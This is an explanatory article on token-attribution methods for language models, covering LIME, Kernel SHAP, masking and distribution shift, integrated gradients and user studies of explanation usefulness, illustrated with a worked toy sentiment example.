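# Token-attribution explanations for pretrained language models: LIME, integrated gradients, relevance pooling and the evidence from user studies

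## What a token attribution claims

A token attribution gives each piece of a text a number that measures how much it contributed to a language model's output. Software usually displays the numbers as coloured highlights. In a hotel review that a model has labelled negative, "not" might appear in dark red and "kind" in pale green. Token attribution is a form of feature attribution, which can also score the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes feature attribution as one of the main interfaces between complex predictive models and their users.

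What such a number means depends on how the model processes the text and on which of its outputs the number refers to.

### From text to a score

A pretrained language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable parameters that has learned from a large amount of text to predict missing or upcoming words. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text, so a list of whole words would always miss some. The most common solution, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new token, tens of thousands of times. The finished lists hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words are a single token, but a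 word missing from the sample is split into several ("lower" might become "low" and "er"). Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. For example, one recipe sentence of 14 English words takes 18 tokens, including punctuation, while its 16-word Spanish original takes 33.

Splitting words into tokens matters for attribution because people reason about words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, gives the blood pressure reading 68/40 as an example of a term that tokenizers often split. A highlight on one fragment of it would be hard to interpret. The audit compares models with three incompatible token lists and scores whole words throughout.

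The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In BERT, the 2019 model used in many attribution experiments, the list has 768 numbers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. The layers repeatedly update each token's numbers with information from the other tokens, so "good" after "not" ends up with different numbers from "good" after "very". This helps the model but makes it harder to explain. By the last layer, the influence of each input token has spread across the whole text, so there is no separate share for "good" to read off.

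BERT learned by filling gaps. Its training procedure picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of them behind a special mask token, and adjusted the parameters so that the original tokens became more probable. GPT, Claude and Llama learned instead to predict each token from the tokens before it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explain. Neither exercise yields a verdict on a hotel review. To get one from BERT, engineers fine-tune it: they put a small classifier on top and continue training on reviews that people have labelled. The classifier takes the final vector $h$ of a marker token at the front of the input and multiplies it by a table of weights $W$ with one column per class:

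$$(s_{\text{positive}},\, s_{\text{negative}},\, s_{\text{neutral}}) = hW.$$

The softmax function turns these class scores, or logits, into probabilities that sum to one. Fine-tuning sets the weights in $W$ and often also changes the last few layers of BERT.

A generative model can do the same job without a new classifier. A user gives it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

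An attribution explains a single number, the target score. For a classifier, this is usually the logit or probability of one class, and for a generative model, the logit or log-probability of one generated token. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) defines a token's relevance with respect to one class of interest, so the same token would have a different relevance for a different class. A long generated answer has a probability for every token, so explaining the answer requires first picking one of these numbers or deciding how to combine them.

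### Local and global, post-hoc and inherent

A token attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one output for one input. A strong score for "good" in one review therefore implies nothing about "good" in the next. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across many inputs, for example the kinds of linguistic information it relies on. Most work on language uses local explanations, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this is because individual predictions are easier to inspect and check.

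Most token attributions are also post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after its training, without changing it. LIME, which deletes words and observes the output, and integrated gradients, which follows the output along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, are both post-hoc methods. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out that these methods cannot harm the model's performance and remain available after something has gone wrong and a court or regulator wants an explanation. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, objects that post-hoc methods rely on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation.

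In an inherently interpretable model, that computation supplies the explanation. The simplest case is a linear model over words, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights of the words present. The label must be applied more carefully to larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, only with respect to named kinds of attribution. Two of its conditions are that the attribution must predict the effect of an intervention on the model within a stated tolerance, and that training must have prepared the model for that intervention. The paper does not claim that a person could understand every part of such a model. The 2021 survey also cites a warning from Jacovi and Goldberg that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs verification like any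 other.

### Three words and several answers

A toy model makes it possible to see what an attribution can and cannot settle. Take the review "Not good. Kind staff." and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 when "not", "good" and "kind" are present and 0 when they are absent. The model's score for positive sentiment is

$$f = 2b - 4ab + c.$$

"Good" adds 2 to the score and "kind" adds 1. "Not" has no effect by itself, but together with "good" it subtracts 4. "Staff" has no effect. The full review scores $2 - 4 + 1 = -1$, and an empty text scores 0.

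One natural way to measure how much "good" contributed to the $-1$ is to delete it. "Not. Kind staff." scores $+1$, so including "good" lowered the score by 2. This procedure, called leave-one-out, gives $-4$ for "not" (the review scores 3 without it) and $+1$ for "kind". Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use the same subtraction to define input attribution for Steerling-8B, as the logit with the token present minus the logit with the token replaced by a stand-in for absence.

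Another natural test is to add the word to an empty text, where "good" raises the score from 0 to 2. So the same word in the same formula contributes $-2$ or $+2$ depending on the test, and both results are correct.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, offers a compromise. It is the average change from adding "good", taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time. Adding "good" changes the score by +2 in the half of the orders where it comes before "not" and by −2 in the half where it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.

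| Measure of contribution | "not" | "good" | "kind" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word from the full review | −4 | −2 | +1 | −5 |
| Add the word to an empty text | 0 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Average over all orders of adding words (Shapley value) | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Only the Shapley values add up to $-1$, the difference between the full review and the empty text. This property, called completeness, is one reason to prefer them, but they give "good" a score of 0 even though the word had a large effect in both directions. "Kind" gets $+1$ under every measure because it does not interact with any other word. The three rows disagree on "good" and "not" only because of the interaction term $-4ab$, and would agree without it. Since the whole formula is already known, learning more about the model would not resolve the disagreement, and one has to choose which comparison matters.

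Sarpong and Commey make the same point with an even smaller example, the product $x_1x_2$ with both variables equal to 1. Integrated gradients gives each variable half the credit when the baseline (the reference input) is $(0,0)$, but gives all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1,0)$. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid relative to their baselines, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

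Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods, including LIME, differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the feature's influence. In the table above, only the summary varies.

The attributions also depend on the choice of behaviour. If the target score is the probability of a positive label, $1/(1+e^{-f})$, instead of $f$ itself, leave-one-out gives about $-0.68$ for "not", $-0.46$ for "good" and $+0.15$ for "kind". "Not" now counts for about one and a half times as much as "good", instead of twice as much.

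Removing a word is harder in a real model than in the toy model, where setting $b$ to 0 is part of the definition. A real model needs text as input. Deleting "good" leaves the odd fragment "Not. Kind staff." Replacing it with a mask token keeps the positions of the other words, but *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* points out that this token does not appear in the pretraining of generative models. It does appear in BERT's pretraining, but not in ordinary fine-tuning or use. If the model was not trained on inputs of this kind, part of the measured change may be due to the strange text rather than the missing word.

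Under any of these choices, an attribution makes a claim about the model. A score of $-2$ for "good" describes how the model's output responds to that word. It is not evidence of what the guest thought of the hotel or whether "negative" is the right label.

### The argument for showing highlights

Why show these numbers to people? *CafGa* (2025), which presents a tool for building attributions over words and phrases, gives the usual reasons: users can check the model's reasoning and adjust their trust in its predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call the underlying idea an implicit promise, that people who see what a model attends to will understand how it decides. They note that the promise requires an accurate explanation and also requires that the accuracy carry over into human understanding. If better decisions are the goal, the argument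 has four premises:

1. The scores reflect what the model's output depended on.
2. Readers take from the highlights what the scores mean.
3. Readers can then predict the model's outputs, or steer them.
4. Their decisions improve as a result.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and the toy review has an example of each. A method that highlighted "staff" would misrepresent the model, because the formula ignores that word, and even a skilled reader could not correct the error. Researchers can check for such errors without human participants, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the target score changes.

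Even correct scores can mislead readers. Leave-one-out correctly gives "good" a score of $-2$, meaning that this review would score higher without the word. A reader who sees "good" in red could easily conclude that the model treats it as a negative word everywhere, although on its own it adds 2. Some methods give scores with no sign. Wu and Ong, for example, use the length of each token's gradient, which is never negative, so highlights based on it cannot separate words that raised the score from words that lowered it. Experimenters have to ask readers to find out how they interpret a display.

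A reader can understand leave-one-out perfectly and still be unable to predict the model's output on a new input. Suppose the reader wants to know the score when both "not" and "good" are deleted. Adding 4 and 2 to the score of $-1$ gives 5, but the actual score of "Kind staff." is 1. The numbers for single deletions are correct, but they do not determine the effect of deleting both words. Experimenters measure the ability to predict a model's output, called simulatability, by giving people new inputs and asking them to guess the output.

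A hotel manager who can guess every output may still handle the reviews no better than before. The manager may be unable to tell which labels are wrong, or may accept all of them because they come with explanations. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice whether or not the advice was correct. A test of this premise has to compare decisions made with and without highlights, and include cases where the model is wrong.

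The 2021 survey by Madsen and colleagues uses Doshi-Velez and Kim's names for three kinds of evaluation. Functionally grounded evaluation checks the explanation against the model, human-grounded evaluation checks on a simple task whether the explanation is useful to people, and application-grounded evaluation takes place where the system will be used. The survey found that application-grounded evaluation is rare in language research because it takes a lot of time and its results apply to only one setting. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also argues for separating tests of whether people comprehend an explanation from tests of its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model.

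The experiment by Baer and colleagues gives a direct reason for that separation. They simulated both the data and the classifier, so they knew which region of each input determined the output and could control the accuracy of the highlights. The 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 further inputs. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did well above chance. Others predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The inputs were artificial time series, chosen so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. People do have prior knowledge when they read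 text such as a hotel review, so the size of these effects may not carry over. The study still shows that many people can be unable to predict a model even when the highlights are faithful.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues, using an assistant that taught people chess concepts, that most explanations raise user satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. If that also holds for highlighted text, satisfaction ratings are not evidence for any of the four premises.

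## LIME: scoring words by deleting them

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many random combinations of words from a text, so unlike leave-one-out scoring, it tests what happens when several words disappear together. It records the model's score for each shortened text and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed the method to need only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier.

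In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Although the accuracy figure gave no sign of a problem, LIME gave high scores in one post to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

### From a text to coefficients

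Suppose a text has $d$ distinct words. LIME describes each version of the text by a vector $z'$ of $d$ ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word that is present. The original text is all ones. These entries stand for words even if the model itself reads tokens. (The software's idea of a word is crude, though. By default it splits at punctuation, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t".)

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the software creates the shortened texts. LIME first picks how many words to delete, with every number from 1 to $d$ equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and removes every copy of each. By default it creates 5,000 samples, which on average have lost about half of their words.

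The model then scores each sample, normally with the probability of one class.

LIME gives samples close to the original more influence on the fit. It measures closeness by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. For a sample with $s$ deleted words, the distance from the original and the resulting weight are

$$D = 1-\sqrt{1-s/d}, \qquad \pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

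The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software because the code multiplies distances by 100. At that setting, a text missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. "Local" is therefore a loose description, since a text missing half its words still counts half as much as the original. The weight also ignores which words are missing, so removing "not" counts as the same small change as removing "the".

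Finally, LIME looks for the linear formula that best fits the weighted scores:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad g(z')=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j z'_j.$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a sample, $z'$ is its vector of ones and zeros, and $f(z)$ is the model's target score. $G$ is the set of linear formulas, $g$ is one of them, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the sample's weight. The intercept $w_0$ is the prediction for an empty text, and $w_j$ is the attribution of word $j$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if the formula uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the formula with the smallest total. It is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near this text.

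Searching every set of $K$ words would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the formula with only those words. According to the LIME package's documentation, the current default is $K=10$. The software adds words one at a time when $K$ is six or less, and otherwise fits all the words and keeps the $K$ with the largest coefficients. Because only $K$ words are kept, a word with no highlight may still have affected the score.

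### The toy review again

The toy review "Not good. Kind staff." has the score $f=2b-4ab+c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 when "not", "good" and "kind" are present and 0 when they are deleted. These three words make only eight combinations, so we can score them all without sampling.

If all eight count equally, each coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. With "not" the average is $-0.5$ and without it 1.5, so "not" gets $-2$. "Good" has an average of 0.5 either way and gets 0. "Kind" gets $+1$. The intercept is 1, and the fitted formula is

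$$g = 1-2a+0b+c.$$

For the full review, the formula predicts 0, but the model gives $-1$. The formula misses all eight scores by exactly 1 because a sum of separate word effects cannot represent the interaction $-4ab$. It accounts for 56% of the variance in the scores. Highlights alone do not reveal a poor fit, but the software also returns this figure and the surrogate's prediction for the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful the fit is.

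Now suppose each deletion multiplies a text's weight by a constant $r<1$, a simpler rule than LIME's kernel but with the same purpose. With $p=1/(1+r)$, the coefficients are $-4p$, $2-4p$ and $1$, and the intercept is $4p^2$.

| Each deletion divides the weight by | Intercept | "not" | "good" | "kind" | Prediction for full review (true score −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
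| 3 | 2.25 | −3 | −1 | +1 | −0.75 |
| 9 | 3.24 | −3.6 | −1.6 | +1 | −0.96 |
| ever larger numbers (limit) | 4 | −4 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The last row contains the leave-one-out scores, because in the limit only the full review and the three single deletions count, and a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit those four scores exactly. The fit improves near the full review but worsens elsewhere. For an empty text, the prediction rises from 1 to 4, while the true score is 0. If each deletion tripled the weight instead, "good" would get a coefficient of $+1$. The bandwidth therefore also determines which comparison is made, and changing it can change the sign of a word's score.

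### What LIME recovers from simple models

A toy example cannot show whether LIME behaves sensibly in general. Mardaoui and Garreau studied the default text version mathematically, leaving out only the step that selects a few words. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle around fixed values:

$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{c_d}\Bigl(\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_j f]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_k f]\Bigr).$$

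Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over LIME's random deletions, and the constants $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of distinct words and the bandwidth. When the bandwidth is very large, all samples count equally, and a word's coefficient is approximately proportional to the model's average score when that word is present minus the typical average when some other word is present. The approximation error shrinks in longer texts.

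The formula is linear in $f$, so if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its LIME explanation is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise. A random forest averages many decision trees, so one can study it by studying a single tree. For a tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", LIME gives large positive coefficients to those three words and coefficients near zero to the rest.

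Mardaoui and Garreau also examined linear models over TF-IDF features. TF-IDF gives a word a high value if it is frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. If the model multiplies the TF-IDF value $\phi_j$ of word $j$ by a weight $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j.$$

The factor differs from 1 because the TF-IDF vector always has length one, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The factor is the same for every word, so the ranking is still correct. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, but 100 runs with the default settings on a 29-word example closely matched its result.

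These results are reassuring about models that are already easy to understand, but less so about BERT, where words interact in many ways. Another weakness is the choice of bandwidth, which Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to make. In one of their text examples, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Earlier work by Garreau and von Luxburg on LIME for tabular data found that, under some settings, the coefficients of features can cancel out. "Good" in the toy review is a simple example, because with equal weights its positive effect without "not" exactly offsets its negative effect with "not".

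### Repeated runs and the price of more samples

A review with 30 distinct words has about a billion possible ways to delete words, so LIME uses a tiny random sample of them. Two runs on the same text and model draw different samples and can return different words. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this on tabular breast cancer data. In 100 runs on one case, each selecting five features, only three features appeared consistently.

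Explanations of text classifiers show the same sensitivity. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compares explanations of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers at 1,000 to 7,000 samples with those at the default 5,000. On IMDB film reviews, explanations became more stable as the number of samples rose, but below about 4,000, small changes in that number produced markedly different explanations. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same explanation each time, but this only hides the variation, because another seed would have given a different explanation.

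Theory is little help in choosing a safe number of samples. In Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem, the sample size that guarantees stable coefficients grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which alone exceeds $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth. This is far more than necessary, given how well 5,000 samples worked in their experiments, but the theorem does show that longer texts and narrower bandwidths need more samples.

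Every sample requires a call to the model, and *BayLIME* (2020) identifies these calls as the main target for reducing LIME's running time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop, while a neural network for images took about ten minutes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared explanation methods, allowing about 1,000 passes through a BERT classifier per explanation. Its supplement gives a time of two and a half hours for 500 long documents on one graphics card, or 18 seconds each. LIME has nevertheless stayed popular. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes this to the fact that LIME works with any model and is faster than calculating Shapley values exactly.

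### Kernel SHAP: the same regression with other weights

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would make the regression return Shapley values instead. For word $i$ in a text of $M$ words, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

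where $N$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is a set of words already present, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee justify these values with a uniqueness theorem. They require an explanation's scores to add up to the model's score and to be zero for features absent from the input. They also require that if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much in every context, the word's score does not fall. Among linear explanations of this kind, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's usual settings do not meet all three, as its prediction of 0 for the toy review illustrates.

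The regression returns Shapley values if the penalty $\Omega$ is zero and a text with $|z'|$ words present has the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

For the empty text and the full text, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the formula must match the model exactly on both. This guarantees completeness. The software imposes these two conditions directly and fits the rest.

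For samples between the empty text and the full text, Kernel SHAP's weights differ sharply from LIME's. In a ten-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to both a sample with one word left and a sample with one word missing, while LIME gives them 0.02 and 0.98. Kernel SHAP gives a sample with five words only 0.0014. It thus gives texts near the original no more weight than texts with nearly every word deleted. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports that the choice of weights substantially changes how non-linear effects are divided among features.

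For the toy review, Kernel SHAP gives coefficients of $-2$, $0$ and $+1$, the same as the equal-weight fit, but lowers the intercept from 1 to 0. This makes its prediction for the full review correct, but its predictions for four of the other six texts, including "good" on its own, are off by 2. The coefficients agree only because the words interact in pairs. If a model gave a score of 1 when all three words were present and 0 otherwise, Kernel SHAP would give each word 1/3 and the equal-weight fit would give each 1/4.

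An exact calculation needs a score for all $2^M$ combinations, so for longer texts Kernel SHAP also relies on samples, and its results vary between runs too. The uniqueness theorem also doesn't settle what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to handle absent features. One replaces them independently of the features still present, and the other averages over values that fit those features. The two methods give the same results only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

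### Texts unlike those the model learned from

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit their formulas to the model's responses to damaged text, which may reveal little about how it handles normal text. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it later receives.

The damage grows with the number of deletions. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1 to 5 percentage points on three tasks, whereas LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of that loss comes from removing the words that carry the answer rather than from the oddness of the remaining text, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much.

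Hase and colleagues accept that replacing words changes a given trained model's output unambiguously. Their objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while these scores can depend on other things. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The attribution compares the model's score for the word with its score for the mask token, which never occurred in this training. The mask token's score, and therefore the attribution, depends largely on things such as the random starting values of the parameters.

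The shift can also push predictions in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" after they black out irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and masked inputs. If masking any word tends to push a model towards "negative", every word will appear to support "positive".

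### What to put in the gap

The LIME package deletes words by default. For models that use word order, its documentation describes another setting, which treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces it with the string "UNKWORDZ". This keeps the other words in place but inserts a string that few models will have been trained on.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they used the mask token or the attention mask, which makes the model ignore a token while the others keep their positions. Deleting tokens outright was up to 4.7 points worse than using the attention mask. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token, and filling the gaps with plausible words was often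 more than 10 points worse than the best method.

When words are replaced with plausible alternatives, low accuracy can result from a change of meaning as well as from strange text. For example, if a language model replaces "great" with "terrible", the new review reads naturally and the classifier is right to change its answer, but the test counts this as an error.

A more basic problem with filling gaps is that an easily predicted word scores close to zero, however much the classifier depends on it. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing a token with the words a language model suggests and averaging the classifier's outputs, weighted by each word's probability. Pham and colleagues tested this on the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." BERT assigns nearly all the probability before "air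 balloons" to "hot", so the procedure puts "hot" back and the classifier's output barely changes. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. Across six measures and three datasets, they found no evidence that the method improves on simple leave-one-out.

Filling in deleted words helped LIME a little more, as one might expect, since LIME removes much more text. Pham and colleagues had BERT replace the deleted words in LIME's samples. When they removed the top-scoring words from the training data and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell slightly further than with ordinary LIME, a sign that those words were more informative. However, the scores matched the words that people had marked as important slightly less well than ordinary LIME's did.

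Newer language models can write more fluent replacements. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps while keeping every other word unchanged. An earlier method let a model paraphrase freely, which changes many words at once and makes it hard to tell which one mattered. LIME-LLM uses only 20 samples per text, half written to preserve the predicted label and half to change it. On 150 texts, its scores matched human highlights better than LIME's on all three tasks, by 34% to 135% on a standard ranking measure.

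That is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but only weak evidence that they are faithful. The language model is told which label to aim for, and the method masks likely sentiment words, so the model's knowledge of what people find important can affect the scores. This would increase agreement with human highlights even if the classifier relied on something else. The test also left out every text that the classifier got wrong, where its reasons are most likely to differ from a person's.

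Another approach corrects the model's output instead of changing the damaged text. Sridhar and colleagues add a small linear layer to the output of a frozen model and train the layer so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on the original inputs. The method needs only the model's class scores, and it reduced missingness bias in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. Their main comparison of LIME and SHAP explanations used brain scans, so it is less certain that the method improves explanations that highlight words.

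Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the model in advance by adding a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens. Steerling-8B uses the same principle. Someone who can only query a finished model cannot do this, and anyone who retrains a model gets explanations of the new model, which may not rely on the same words as the old one.

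## Integrated gradients: scoring tokens along a path from a baseline

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs. Anyone who also has the model's parameters can compute its gradient, the rate at which the target score changes as each number in the input changes. Standard software already computes gradients because training depends on them. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token, whereas LIME by default makes 5,000 forward passes for the same text.

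### Gradient × input

In a linear model, a feature contributes its weight times its value. Gradient × input carries this rule over to neural networks by using the gradient as the weight. To try it on the toy review "Not good. Kind staff.", let $a$, $b$ and $c$ take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient of $f=2b-4ab+c$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}=-4b,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}=2-4a,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}=1.$$

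In the full review all three variables equal 1, so "not" gets $-4$, "good" gets $-2$ and "kind" gets $+1$. These sum to $-5$, but the score only changed by $-1$, from 0 for an empty text. The interaction $-4ab$ enters the gradients of both "not" and "good", so the sum counts it twice. (The numbers match the leave-one-out scores only because this $f$ is a straight line in each variable while the others stay fixed. In a real network the two would differ.)

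Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example of a worse failure. The function $1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone determined. The gradient of the probability is similarly close to 0 when a text classifier is very confident. At a probability of 0.999, moving the logit by 0.1 changes the probability by only about 0.0001. If the target score is the probability rather than the logit, every word gets a tiny attribution, although the ranking of the words stays the same.

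### The path integral

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by starting from a baseline $x'$ and collecting gradients all along the straight line to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the target score, $i$ is the index of an input number, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the input's distance of 2 from the baseline gives $x$ the full credit of 1.

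For the toy review, the baseline is the empty text. Along the line from the baseline to the review, $a=b=c=\alpha$, and the gradients are $-4\alpha$, $2-4\alpha$ and $1$. Their averages are $-2$, $0$ and $+1$, which sum to $-1$, the total change in score. "Good" gets 0 because it raises the score on the first half of the path and lowers it by the same amount on the second half.

Completeness follows from ordinary calculus. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the target score at the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. Each input number moves along the path at its own constant speed $x_i-x'_i$, so the chain rule gives

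$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)=F(x)-F(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. In the toy review, $g(\alpha)=3\alpha-4\alpha^2$, which rises to about 0.56 before it falls to $-1$.

Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

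With a zero baseline and a single step, this formula is gradient × input.

| Steps | "not" | "good" | "kind" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient × input) | −4 | −2 | +1 | −5 |
| 10 | −2.2 | −0.2 | +1 | −1.4 |
| 100 | −2.02 | −0.02 | +1 | −1.04 |
| Exact integral | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is not close enough. The check takes little computation, and LIME has no equivalent, but it only tests whether the attributions add up correctly, which they can do even when the baseline is poor.

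### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that distinguished a faulty explanation from a faulty model. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Gradient × input violates sensitivity in the flat example. Completeness guarantees sensitivity because the one differing feature must then account for the whole difference in output.

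Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass the output score back through the layers by special rules, violate this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function and showed that each method gives the two networks different scores.

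The remaining axioms are less contentious. A feature that does not affect the function's output must get a score of zero. Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values must get equal scores. If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes as desirable for voting ensembles.

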